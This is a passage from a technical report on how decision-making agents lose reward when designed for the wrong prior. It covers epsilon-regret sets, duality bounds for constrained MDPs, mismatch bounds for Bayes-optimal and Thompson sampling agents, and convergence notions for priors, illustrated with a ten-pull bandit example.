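The calculations so far assumed the true distribution β was known. A designer often doesn't know β, but can say how much loss is acceptable. For a tolerance ε, the ε-regret set of a policy π contains every distribution β with R(π, β) ≤ ε. The designer then only has to judge whether the true distribution is in that set, which takes less knowledge than specifying it.

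### One linear inequality for each rival policy

A policy loses at most ε exactly when no rival beats it by more than ε. For each rival π′, this means

Σ β(μ) [U(π′, μ) − U(π, μ)] ≤ ε.

The differences in brackets are fixed numbers, so the inequality is linear in β, and the distributions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The ε-regret set is the overlap of all these regions, so it is convex. If there are finitely many rival policies, it is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners.

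In the ten-pull example with ε = 0.25, the always-safe policy is near-optimal when 5.5p − 0.5 ≤ 0.25, which means p ≤ 3/22 (about 0.136). The policy that tries the risky arm once is near-optimal when 0.5 − 5.5p ≤ 0.25, which holds for every p from 1/22 (about 0.045) to 1. Both policies are near-optimal when p is between 1/22 and 3/22.

A third environment turns the interval into a region of the plane. Suppose that in a mediocre environment the risky arm always pays 0.6. One pull still reveals the environment, and trying the arm once earns 6 there, compared with 5 for always playing safe. If the good environment has probability g and the mediocre one m, the always-safe policy stays within 0.25 when

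5.5g + 1.5m ≤ 0.75.

This set is a triangle. Suppose the designer knows only that g is at most 0.05 and m is at most 0.3, which limits the possible distributions to a rectangle. The always-safe policy loses 0.225 at the corner where g and m are both at their maximum and nothing at the other three. Since the loss is convex, checking these four corners is enough to show that the policy loses at most 0.225 anywhere in the rectangle.

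Checking each corner requires the optimal value U* there, which means solving an adaptive problem. Estimating U* from an incomplete list of rival policies understates the loss and makes the set too large. An upper bound on U* is safer because it can only overstate the loss, which makes the set too small.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, study the same set for ε = 0, with acts in place of policies. They imagine a committee of experts and ask how widely the experts' probabilities can differ while every expert still considers the same act optimal. Allowing a tolerance ε > 0 changes only the right-hand side of each inequality.

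### When the agent can see its starting state

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, compute such sets for distributions over the starting state instead of the environment. The two unknowns are closely related, because one can combine several environments into a single large process whose starting state includes the identity of the environment. The agent sees the whole state in their setting, but in the problems considered so far it can't see which environment it is in.

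Without constraints, this removes the problem. If v^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from starting state s, then the policy's expected return under β is Σ β(s) v^π(s). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard theorem that a finite MDP with discounted rewards has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Changing β changes only the weights in the sum, so this policy stays optimal and its mismatch loss is always zero. In the ten-pull example, labelling the machine "good" or "bad" would have this effect. The agent would pull the risky arm ten times on good machines and the safe arm ten times on bad ones, and earn the oracle's return for every p.

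The starting distribution matters again if the agent must take the same action in several states. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) studies a restriction of this kind, in which the agent chooses one compromise action for a group of states based on average performance across them. An agent that can't see its environment is similarly restricted, since its first pull must be the same whether the machine is good or bad.

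The one exception with an observed state and no constraints is that a policy optimal for one starting distribution can behave badly in states it never reaches from there. In an example from Grand-Clément, the best action at the usual starting state bypasses a second state, so the policy's action at that second state has no effect on its return and may be wrong. With a discount factor of 0.5, the right action there is worth 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so a policy that takes the wrong one would lose 1 if every episode started there. A design distribution that gives every state some probability rules this out.

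### Constraints that hold only on average

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping other expected totals, such as energy use or time spent in danger, within limits. The limits apply to the average over all starting states and episodes, so a policy may exceed them from some starting states if it stays far enough below them from others.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Haviv in which the expected time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state x, the process moves with probability one half to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the agent chooses between an option that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 but spends 10% of its time in bad states. If the process starts at x, choosing the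 $20 option would bring the expected time in bad states to 15%, so the agent must choose the $10 option. If it starts at y, the $20 option is within the limit, so the policy tuned to x earns $10 less per step than it could.

Chong and colleagues note that this kind of constraint is odd because the time the agent might have spent in the worthless region still restricts its choice at y, where it already knows that it has avoided that region. For resource constraints, *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) attributes the difficulty to the state not recording resource use. Adding resource use to the state restores a policy that is optimal from every start, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources.

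A change to the ten-pull example shows how an average limit affects the optimal value. Suppose that each machine has a label, that each risky pull uses one unit of energy, and that average use may not exceed four units per episode. The agent always plays safe on bad machines. On good machines, every risky pull adds 0.5 to its return, so it makes as many as the budget allows. The best expected return is

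V*(p) = min(5 + 5p, 7).

This curve rises until the budget runs out at p = 0.4, then stays flat. It is concave, whereas the optimal value with a hidden environment is convex.

The general argument uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Rewards and constraint totals are linear in these counts. If we average the counts of the optimal policies for two starting distributions, the result satisfies the constraints for the averaged starting distribution, and some policy produces it. V* at the averaged distribution is therefore at least the average of V* at the two original distributions. It can be higher, because the agent can use budget left over from one group of starting states in the other. With a hidden environment, there is no budget to share, and mixing two distributions forces the agent to use one policy where it could have used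 two.

For a fixed policy, the loss is now a concave function minus a linear one, so it is concave. Checking the loss only at a region's corners then fails, because a concave function can be higher inside the region than at any corner. Suppose the designer tunes the policy to p = 0.8. The policy makes five risky pulls on each good machine, which uses exactly the energy limit of four at p = 0.8, and earns 5 + 2.5p. Its loss is 2.5p up to p = 0.4 and 2 − 2.5p from there to 0.8. A designer who checked only p = 0 and p = 0.8 would find no loss and miss a loss of 1 at p = 0.4. With ε = 0.25, the ε-regret set is two separate intervals, 0 to 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.8. Above 0.8 the policy exceeds the energy limit.

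Tercan and Ozay mention that a policy that takes the starting state into account can be robust to every starting distribution, but finding it requires solving a separate problem for each starting state. In the example, such a policy would make four risky pulls on every good machine. It never exceeds the limit, but it can't use the energy saved on bad machines, and at p = 0.4 it loses 1.2.

A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted policy, which would make its loss negative. Tercan and Ozay therefore say that a policy has (δ, ε)-regret if it exceeds each limit by at most δ and earns at most ε less than the best policy allowed the same excess. At p = 0.8, a policy that makes ten risky pulls on every good machine earns 9, more than the permitted maximum of 7, but uses eight units on average. It has (4, 0)-regret. For the sets they compute, Tercan and Ozay take δ =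 0, so the policy must satisfy every limit.

### An upper bound from linear programming

Finding the exact set would mean solving the constrained problem again for each β. Tercan and Ozay avoid this with a linear upper bound on V*. They start from the standard linear program for a constrained MDP,

maximise r·ρ subject to Cρ ≥ τ, Ψρ = β and ρ ≥ 0.

Here ρ holds the visit counts, r the rewards, C the quantities under constraint and τ their limits (a cap on a cost becomes a floor on its negative). The condition Ψρ = β says that the visits to each state, minus the discounted arrivals from earlier steps, must equal the probability of starting there. Every linear program of this kind has a dual, which here is

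minimise β·W − τ·λ subject to ΨᵀW ≥ r + Cᵀλ and λ ≥ 0.

Each entry of λ acts as a price on one constraint, and W assigns a value to each starting state once those prices are included. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Solve the dual for the design distribution β₀, which gives W₀ and λ₀.
2. The starting distribution appears only in the quantity to be minimised, not in the dual's constraints. W₀ and λ₀ therefore satisfy those constraints for every other β too.
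3. The dual is a minimisation whose optimum equals V*(β), so any values that satisfy its constraints give an upper bound.

Hence, for every β,

V*(β) ≤ β·W₀ − τ·λ₀.

The two sides are equal at β₀, and the right-hand side is linear in β, so its graph is a line or plane that touches the concave curve from above.

Replacing V* with this bound gives a set that is easy to compute. Write V_r and V_c for the vectors of the policy's expected reward and constraint totals from each starting state. The policy certainly has a loss of at most ε if

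β·(W₀ − V_r) − τ·λ₀ ≤ ε

and β·V_c ≥ τ for each constraint. All of these inequalities are linear, so they define a polytope. It lies inside the true ε-regret set, because the bound can overstate the loss but never understate it. A distribution outside the polytope may still be acceptable.

In the energy example with β₀ at p = 0.8, the price of a unit of energy is 0.5 and the upper bound is 7 for every p. The first inequality becomes 7 − (5 + 2.5p) ≤ 0.25, or p ≥ 0.7, and the energy limit requires p ≤ 0.8, so the polytope is the interval from 0.7 to 0.8. It leaves out the interval from 0 to 0.1. No convex inner set could contain both intervals, because it would also have to contain the distributions between them.

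With the same upper bound on the loss, checking only the corners of a region with flat sides is valid again, because the bound is linear in β and so is largest at a corner. For regions with too many corners to list, Tercan and Ozay give an equivalent linear program.

They also derive two other bounds. One comes from perturbation theory and grows with the distance between β and β₀. It also gives a lower bound on V*, which yields a set guaranteed to contain the true set. The other uses the concavity of V* and requires solving the constrained problem once for the uniform distribution and once for every starting state.

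### Results on random problems and a pendulum

Tercan and Ozay compared the bounds on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They used a uniform design distribution and 150 other starting distributions, grouped by total variation distance from it (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). The table shows the median gap between each upper bound and the true optimal value, as a percentage of that value.

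| Distance from the design distribution | Duality bound | Perturbation bound | Concavity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.014% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.048% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.297% | 9.1% | 61.2% |

The duality bound was by far the tightest, although medians don't show how it does in the worst cases.

Tercan and Ozay's second test was a pendulum that the agent must balance upright by applying torque at its pivot. The lower half of the pendulum's circle is under water. One constraint limits the expected time under water, and the other limits expected energy. They divided angle and speed into 50 bins each, giving 2,500 states, and used seven levels of torque.

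They tuned one policy to starts near the top, one to starts near the bottom and one to the uniform distribution. For each policy they computed the polytope for ε = 0.01, then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how many fell inside it. For comparison, they re-solved the constrained problem for each sample to find the true loss.

| Design distribution | Share inside the polytope | Share inside the true set |
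|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Near the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The polytope method took 0.03 seconds, and the exact calculation took about 16 minutes. The polytope missed seven acceptable samples for the top-start policy and, to two decimal places, none for the other two policies.

The top-start policy usually failed by breaking the energy limit. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque, so the policy could use a lot of torque in other states while keeping its average within the limit. When more episodes start in those states, it exceeds the limit. The other two policies use torque more cautiously and stay within the limits under more distributions, but tend to have slightly higher regret. This may be enough to exclude almost every sample when the tolerance ε is as small as 0.01, so the bottom-start policy could do much better at a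 larger ε.

Tercan and Ozay also estimated the worst loss of the top-start policy over a region consisting of all mixtures of three sampled distributions outside the policy's true 0.01-regret set. They applied the duality bound at these three distributions and found that the loss was at most 0.29 anywhere in the region. They then calculated the true loss at sampled points within the region and found a loss of 0.24, so the worst loss is between 0.24 and 0.29.

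### What the size of the set measures

Tercan and Ozay measure the set's size by the share of sampled starting distributions that fall inside it, and propose that size as a measure of robustness. The share estimates the probability that the policy is acceptable for a starting distribution drawn by that sampling method. It estimates the probability that the policy will be acceptable in deployment only if deployment distributions arise in the same way.

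They drew the starting distributions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities, but don't give its parameters, which can matter a great deal. If all the parameters equal 1, every starting distribution is equally likely, but with 2,500 states the random differences largely average out. The standard deviation of a fixed policy's expected return between draws is then only one fiftieth of its standard deviation across starting states, so nearly every draw gives the policy about the same expected return as the uniform distribution does. If the parameters are all 1/2,500, most of the probability in each draw falls on a few states, and the fraction rises from one fiftieth to about 0.7.

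A related effect may partly explain the uniform policy's share of 0.51. If a policy uses its whole budget under the uniform distribution, even a small change in the starting distribution can push it over the limit. If the samples scatter evenly around the uniform distribution, about half of them would push it over. Allowing a small violation δ could then increase the share considerably.

Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of the set's size that don't require sampling. One is the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set, and the other is the size of the largest cube-like shape that fits inside it. They recommend reporting both, because the first can make a long, thin set look large and the second can underestimate the set's size.

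In the ten-pull example, again with ε = 0.25, drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a share of 0.14 for the always-safe policy and 0.95 for the policy that tries the risky arm once. If p instead comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has mean 0.1 and so makes good machines rare, the shares become 0.73 and 0.66. The always-safe policy now has the larger share, but its worst-case loss is still ten times that of the other policy.

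## Bounding the loss from the distance between two priors

Finding the exact ε-regret set requires the optimal value U* for every candidate distribution. Even one U* may be impractical to compute when the environment is hidden and the horizon is long. A designer who knows roughly how far the design prior is from the true distribution can still bound the loss without solving the adaptive problem again.

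The usual measure of the distance between the true distribution β and the design prior β₀ is again total variation. For a finite list of environments, it is half the sum of |β(μ) − β₀(μ)| over the list, which is |p − q| in the ten-pull example. From here on, ε is this distance rather than a tolerated loss, and H is the number of steps.

### The bound for a Bayes-optimal policy

Let π₀ be Bayes-optimal for β₀ and π* for β. Adding and subtracting both policies' returns under β₀ splits the mismatch loss into three differences:

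R(π₀, β) = [U(π*, β) − U(π*, β₀)] + [U(π*, β₀) − U(π₀, β₀)] + [U(π₀, β₀) − U(π₀, β)].

The middle difference is at most zero, because no policy earns more than π₀ under β₀. The outer differences each hold a policy fixed and change only the distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's return in any environment lies between 0 and H. Replacing one distribution with the other shifts a total probability of ε from some environments to others, which changes the average return by at most Hε. Hence

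R(π₀, β) ≤ 2Hε.

The bound holds for any number of environments and for priors that give some environment zero weight. In the ten-pull example with q = 1, the worst of the Bayes-optimal policies pulls the risky arm ten times whatever happens. If p is really 0.9, this policy earns 9 against an optimum of 9.45. The loss of 0.45 is within the bound of 2 because the environment the prior left out occurs in only a tenth of episodes.

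If π₀ falls short of the best return under β₀ by δ, the middle difference can be as large as δ and the bound becomes 2Hε + δ. This is usually the version that applies to a trained network.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Suppose the agent's first action commits it to one of two arms for all H steps. In one environment, arm A gives a reward of 1 per step and arm B gives 0; in the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent whose prior gives the first environment a probability just below 1/2 commits to B. If the true probability is 1/2 + ε, the expected return is H(1/2 − ε) from B and H(1/2 + ε) from A, so the loss is 2Hε.

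*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) proves a bound of this form for agents that train on an estimated prior. It measures the distance by the full sum of absolute differences, which is 2ε, so its bound is 4Hε when the largest cost per step is 1.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, study a controller that has a prior over a hidden state and receives observations of it. An unknown environment is a hidden state that never changes, so their results apply here too. For costs discounted by a factor γ per step, they show that a policy tuned to the wrong prior costs at most

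2 · C/(1 − γ) · ‖β − β₀‖

more than the best policy, where C is the largest cost per step. Their total variation distance ‖β − β₀‖ is also twice the one used here, so the bound equals 4Cε/(1 − γ), with 1/(1 − γ) in the role of the horizon. A factor of 4 is right if costs can have either sign. Kara and Yüksel assume non-negative costs, for which the argument above gives 2Cε/(1 − γ). They also prove a bound half the size of their own, but it limits a different quantity, the change in the optimal cost when the prior changes.

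### Using how much the returns vary

The bound 2Hε allows for policies that earn nothing in one environment and the maximum in another. Many policies vary much less. Define the span of a policy as its highest return in any environment minus its lowest. The same three differences then give

R(π₀, β) ≤ ε [span(π*) + span(π₀)].

Suppose the design prior in the ten-pull example is 0.05 and the true p is 0.15, so ε = 0.1. The policy in use always plays the safe arm and earns 5 in both environments, so its span is 0. The Bayes-optimal policy for 0.15 tries the risky arm once and earns 10 in one environment and 4.5 in the other, so its span is 5.5.

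| What the designer uses | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| The horizon and the distance | 2 |
| Also the span of the policy in use | 1 |
| Also the span of the best policy for the true prior | 0.55 |
| Exact calculation | 0.325 |

The second row is often more practical because a designer can estimate the span of the policy in use by simulating it in each environment. The best policy for the true prior is usually unknown, and its span may be as large as H.

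The remaining gap between 0.55 and 0.325 comes from the middle difference, which the bound replaces with zero. At p = 0.05, the always-safe policy earns 5 and trying the risky arm once earns 4.775. The design policy therefore starts with an advantage of 0.225, which the change in p must cancel before the policy loses anything. The bound is tight only when two policies earn nearly the same under the design prior.

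The bound also does not reflect how a longer episode changes the agent's behaviour. With 20 pulls or more, a prior of 0.05 is high enough for the agent to try the risky arm, and the loss at p = 0.15 falls to zero, even though 2Hε has grown to 4 by 20 pulls. Whether observations correct a wrong prior over a long run is a separate problem, which *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) treats as filter stability.

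### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

The three-difference argument fails for Thompson sampling. An agent that uses it is generally not optimal even for its own prior, so the middle difference can be positive and large. Simchowitz and colleagues instead compare two Thompson sampling agents in environments drawn from β, one with the correct prior β and one with the wrong prior β₀. They prove that the agents' expected returns differ by at most

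2H²εB,

where B is the largest gap between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms within a single environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most 2H²ε. The proof has four steps:

1. Let the agent with the correct prior generate the histories, and after each history compare the posterior that starts from β with the one that starts from β₀. On average over histories, their total variation distance is at most 2ε.
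2. Since Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the posterior, the two agents' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do.
3. These differences add up over H steps. If the agents' random draws are matched as closely as possible, the chance that they ever act differently during an episode is at most 2Hε.
4. An episode in which they act differently changes the return by at most HB. Multiplying this by 2Hε gives the bound.

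The 2ε in step 1 comes from comparing joint distributions of environment and history. Suppose the same agent acts in two worlds, one where environments are drawn from β and one where they are drawn from β₀. Given the environment, each history has the same probability in both worlds, so the joint distributions are exactly ε apart. Now define a hybrid distribution that draws a history from the β world, then draws an environment from the β₀ posterior given that history. The hybrid differs from the β₀ world only in how often each history occurs, so the two are at most ε apart. By the triangle inequality, the hybrid's distance from the β world is at most 2ε, and this distance equals the average distance between the two posteriors over histories from the β world.

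The limit applies only to the average distance between the posteriors. Suppose two rare environments both produce a signal that no other environment produces. The true prior gives probability 0.01 to the first and zero to the second, and the design prior swaps these probabilities. After the signal, the two posteriors are completely different, but the signal occurs in only 1% of episodes, so the average distance is 0.01.

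The ten-pull example shows how small differences accumulate in step 3. Let p = 0 and q = 0.05. An agent with the correct prior never pulls the risky arm, while an agent with the wrong prior pulls it with probability 0.05 on each step until it has tried it once. Its chance of trying the arm within ten pulls is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which is eight times the distance between the priors. The effect on the return is only about 0.2, because a failed trial loses just half a point. Simchowitz and colleagues use nearly the same problem to show that the factor of H in step 3 is unavoidable.

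### Why exact planning has a factor of H instead of H²

The environment distribution affects a fixed policy's expected return only through the draw of the environment, which happens once per episode. The three-difference argument compares fixed policies, so it counts a probability shift of ε once, as a loss of up to εH. Thompson sampling draws from a posterior at every step, so the wrong prior can change the agent's behaviour at each of the H steps, and each change may affect the rewards on all the remaining steps.

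A Bayes-optimal policy can still react more sharply than Thompson sampling to a small change in the prior. In the ten-pull example, moving the prior from just below 1/11 to just above it reverses the Bayes-optimal policy's first action, while Thompson sampling's action probabilities barely change. But the Bayes-optimal policy switches where both options have the same expected return, so switching at slightly the wrong place loses little return. Thompson sampling doesn't choose its actions to maximise the return over the episode, so its loss isn't limited in this way.

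The two bounds also measure losses against different competitors. With p = 0.15, the expected returns in the example are as follows:

| Agent | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, prior 0.15 | 5.325 |
| Thompson sampling, prior 0.15 | 5.067 |
| Thompson sampling, prior 0.05 | 5.008 |

The Thompson sampling agent has a mismatch loss of 0.317, but only 0.06 of it comes from the wrong prior, and most of the loss would remain with the correct one. A bound on the mismatch loss of Thompson sampling must therefore include its loss under the correct prior in addition to 2H²ε.

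In this case 2H²ε is 20, twice the largest possible return. Using B = 0.5, the gap between the arms, lowers the bound to 10, but two agents' returns can't differ by more than HB = 5. The bound is uninformative when ε is at least 1/(2H), because 2H²εB is then at least HB. That threshold is 0.05 for ten steps and 0.0005 for a thousand. The bound for exact planning stays below the maximum return until ε reaches 1/2, whatever the horizon.

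### Other algorithms that sample from the posterior

Only step 2 of the proof depends on Thompson sampling. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if, after every history, a change in the posterior changes the action probabilities by at most n times as much, with both changes measured in total variation. For these algorithms, the bound becomes 2nH²εB. Any algorithm that chooses its action from n independent posterior samples is n-Monte Carlo, so Thompson sampling has n = 1. k-shot Thompson sampling, which draws k environments and picks the arm with the highest mean in any of them, has n = k.

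Some algorithms do not satisfy any such condition. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that always pulls a particular arm if its prior gives that arm any probability of being best. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can change every action this agent takes. The Bayes-optimal policy also fails the condition because of its abrupt switches, although its return satisfies the stronger bound of 2Hε.

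Algorithms that look ahead have a much larger n. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse one that simulates a reward for each action, updates its posterior and estimates how useful the new information would be. With A actions, k₁ simulations per action and k₂ samples after each simulation, n = A·k₁·(2k₂ + 3). The version in their experiments uses 20 arms and ten samples at both levels, so n is 4,600. Over ten steps, the bound is then informative only if ε is below about 1/92,000. This threshold comes from a worst-case calculation, so the algorithm may be less sensitive in practice.

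The general bound depends on the number of arms only through n. Simchowitz and colleagues also extend it to arms with unbounded means, provided the prior's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. A term that grows with the square root of a logarithm then replaces the arm gap B. The proof doesn't use the structure of a bandit, so a version of the bound also holds for MDPs and for problems with hidden states. The result can be much weaker when the system's state can grow without limit, because the agent with the wrong prior may reach states with far lower rewards.

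### Two priors that produce a loss of order H²

Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss can actually grow as H², using a bandit with a very large number of ordinary arms and one special arm. One ordinary arm, chosen at random, gives a reward near 1, and the others give rewards near 0. With probability ε, the special arm gives a reward of exactly 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward whose exact size identifies the good ordinary arm. The wrong prior is the same except that the special arm is never best, so the priors are ε apart.

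At each step, Thompson sampling draws an environment and pulls the arm that is best in it, so an agent with the correct prior pulls the special arm with probability about ε. If it does so at step h, it learns which arm is best and earns nearly 1 on each of the remaining H − h steps. Summed over h, the expected gain is about εH²/2. An agent with the wrong prior never pulls the special arm and keeps guessing among the ordinary ones, so the difference between the agents is about a quarter of the upper bound. This result requires a long horizon, many more arms than steps, and an ε much smaller than 1/H.

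With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the difference is about 0.5 and the upper bound is 2. A Bayes-optimal agent under either prior pulls the special arm first and earns about 99 over the episode. Using the wrong prior can hurt it only when the special arm pays 1, an outcome to which that prior gives zero probability, so its mismatch loss is at most about Hε, or 0.01. Both Thompson sampling agents earn close to nothing, about 98 points less than the Bayes-optimal policy, so the difference of 0.5 between them is a small part of what they lose.

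Simchowitz and colleagues call their construction contrived and hope that analyzing particular families of priors will give better bounds. The H² rate is therefore a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller, as in the ten-pull example.

### Why closeness in total variation is enough

Total variation distance is a strict measure because it treats two environments as entirely different even when their parameters are almost equal. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is stricter. By Pinsker's inequality, ε is at most the square root of half the divergence (in natural-logarithm units), so a small divergence guarantees a small loss. But a small ε does not guarantee a small divergence. If the design prior omits an environment with true probability 0.001, the divergence of the true distribution from the prior is infinite, but ε may be only 0.001.

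Weak convergence is a less strict condition than convergence in total variation. A sequence of priors converges weakly to a limit if the average of every bounded, continuous function of the environment converges to its average under the limit. In this sense, a prior concentrated on a payment of 0.501 is close to one concentrated on 0.5, though their total variation distance is 1. This closeness can be misleading in a decision problem, because a tiny difference in payments may carry information.

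A modified version of the ten-pull example shows this. Suppose the good environment has probability 0.3, and the designer wrongly believes that the safe arm pays 0.501 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. Under this design prior, one safe pull identifies the environment, so the best policy is to pull the safe arm once, then switch to the risky arm if it pays 0.501 and stay with the safe arm otherwise. The designer expects this policy to earn about 6.35. The safe arm actually pays 0.5 in both environments, so the agent always infers that it is in the bad one, stays with the safe arm and earns 5. Trying the risky arm first would have earned 6.15 on average, so the loss is 1.15.

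Replacing 0.501 with 0.5001, or with any other payment slightly above 0.5, leaves the loss at 1.15. As the payment approaches 0.5, the design priors converge weakly to the true one, but the loss does not shrink. The total variation distance stays at 0.3, correctly indicating that the priors are far apart.

### The erasure-channel counterexample

Kara and Yüksel use the same effect to show that the optimal cost can jump under weak convergence. A hidden number X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller receives the true value of X half the time and a 0 otherwise. It then guesses X, and its cost is the squared error. Under the approximating priors, X is 1/n or 1 with equal probability. These priors converge weakly to the true prior as n grows.

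Under the true prior, the controller receives a 0 with probability 3/4, and X is 1 in a third of those cases. Its best guess after a 0 is therefore 1/3. The expected cost is ½·(1/3)² + ¼·(2/3)² = 1/6.

Under an approximating prior, X is never 0, so a 0 occurs only when the signal is lost. The two possible values of X are then still equally likely, and the best guess is (1 + 1/n)/2, which approaches 1/2. A lost signal is the only source of error and occurs half the time, so the optimal cost is (1 − 1/n)²/8, which approaches 1/8.

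Kara and Yüksel print a limit of 3/16 for this last quantity, which appears to be a mistake. Their calculation gives the guess near 1/2 a weight of 1/2 for the lower value of X and 1/4 for the upper one. These are the probabilities of receiving a 0 under the true prior. The figure of 3/16 is therefore the cost of using the wrongly tuned policy under the true prior:

½·(1/2)² + ¼·(1/2)² = 3/16.

| Quantity | Limit as n grows |
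|---|---|
| Lowest cost under the true prior | 1/6 |
| Cost of the wrongly tuned policy under the true prior | 3/16 |
| Lowest cost under the approximating priors | 1/8 |

Another theorem in the same paper supports the correction. For channels of this type, Kara and Yüksel prove that the optimal costs under weakly converging priors cannot approach a limit above the optimal cost under the true prior. That cost is 1/6 here, so a limit of 3/16 would violate the theorem, while 1/8 satisfies it. They are still right that the optimal cost jumps, since 1/8 differs from 1/6. The printed 3/16 also gives a mismatch loss that tends to 3/16 − 1/6 = 1/48 instead of zero, which they didn't claim for this example.

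Under the theorem's conditions, a sequence of weakly converging priors can make a problem look easier than it is, but in the limit it can't make the problem look harder. The modified bandit above also looks easier than it is, with an expected return of 6.35 under the design prior and a true optimum of 6.15.

Kara and Yüksel use a different example to show directly that the mismatch loss can persist. The true prior is uniform between 0 and 1, while the approximating priors divide the interval into ever finer strips, doubling the density on every other strip and leaving the rest empty. The controller sees the true number half the time and a random one otherwise. If the number falls in an empty strip, a controller with the wrong prior treats it as noise. As the strips get finer, the loss tends to 2/27 − 1/16 = 5/432. These priors converge setwise, meaning that the probability of every fixed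 event converges, which is stronger than weak convergence. Convergence in total variation also requires the probabilities to converge uniformly over all events, and here the distance remains 1/2.

### When weak convergence is sufficient

All of these failures involve observations that perfectly distinguish almost identical environments. Noise in the observations can prevent such failures. If every payment in the modified bandit had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten pulls would reveal almost nothing about a difference of 0.001. A policy tuned to the slightly wrong payments could then gain little by relying on that difference.

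Kara and Yüksel make this precise for multi-step problems with discounted costs. They prove that the mismatch loss tends to zero under weak convergence of the priors if four conditions hold:

- The distribution of the next state varies continuously, in the weak sense, with the current state and action.
- The distribution of observations varies continuously with the state, in total variation.
- The cost per step is non-negative, bounded and continuous in the state and action.
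- The set of actions is compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded.

The condition on observations excludes the erasure channel, where moving X from 0 to 1/n changes the message from 0 to a recognisably different number. It also excludes a sensor that reports only whether a quantity is above a threshold, because a tiny movement across it changes the report. Adding noise with a continuous density to the measurement satisfies the condition.

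The result gives no rate, but stronger smoothness assumptions do. The Wasserstein distance W₁ between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For a single decision, Kara and Yüksel assume that the cost, multiplied by the probability density of the observation, changes by at most α per unit change in the state. They show that the optimal costs under two priors then differ by at most αW₁. Their proof gives the same bound for the cost of any fixed policy, so the three-difference argument gives a mismatch loss of at most 2αW₁.

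Rimon and colleagues provide the corresponding step for longer episodes. They describe each environment by a vector of parameters and assume that changing the parameters by d changes the joint distribution of the next cost and state by at most K·d, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Any adaptive policy's expected total cost then changes by at most C·K·d·H², where C is the largest cost per step and H is the horizon. Combined with the three-difference argument, this bounds the mismatch loss by 2CKH²W₁. The H² factor arises much as it does for Thompson sampling, because a small difference can alter the history at any of H steps and each alteration can change the total cost by up to CH.

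Suppose the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.900 on good machines and 0 otherwise, but the designer believes the probability is 0.901. If every machine is good, the total variation distance between the priors is 1 and the bound 2Hε is useless. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, and K is 2, so the smooth bound limits the loss over ten pulls to 0.4. For the deterministic payments in the modified bandit, no finite K exists, so the smooth bound does not apply.

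Rimon and colleagues require the cost distributions to be close, which is stricter than requiring the average costs to be close. They explain that an adaptive policy can respond to the exact cost it observes, so two nearly equal costs may lead to very different actions.

The choice of distance matters most for a prior built from a finite sample of environments. If the true distribution is continuous, the sample's distribution converges weakly to it with probability 1, but the total variation distance between the two is 1 at every sample size. The bound 2Hε is therefore uninformative unless the designer first smooths the sample, while the Wasserstein bound can apply without smoothing.

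## Checking whether experience will correct a wrong prior

The bounds on the loss grow with the horizon because the agent can lose more reward in a longer episode. A longer episode also gives the agent more observations, but an agent that chooses what it observes can keep a wrong prior for as long as it runs. Many statisticians expect enough data to outweigh any reasonable prior, and this is nearly true for prediction. If it were also true for agents that choose their observations, a wrong prior would matter only at the start.

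### The guarantee for prediction

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, measure a predictor's error by how much its expected log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true environment. Suppose that environments come from β and that the predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from β₀. If the two priors give positive weight to the same environments, the average error over T observations is at most

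KL(β‖β₀)/T + a learning term,

where KL is the relative entropy. The learning term bounds the error of a predictor that starts from the correct prior, and it too vanishes as T grows.

The wrong prior's share of the error has a short proof:

1. Take one predictor that starts from β₀ and another that starts from β. The first one's total excess log-loss is the relative entropy between the distributions that the two assign to the whole sequence of observations.
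2. Now compare the joint distributions of environment and sequence. Given the environment, the sequence has the same distribution under both priors, so the relative entropy of the joint distributions is KL(β‖β₀).
3. Leaving the environment out of the comparison can only lower the relative entropy.

The total is therefore at most KL(β‖β₀), however long the sequence. This argument needs β₀ to be positive only where β is.

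Suppose an observer watches someone pull the risky arm in the ten-pull example, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. The wrong prior increases the observer's expected log-loss by 0.83 nats (units of log-loss computed with natural logarithms). The whole increase comes from predicting the first payment, which reveals the environment.

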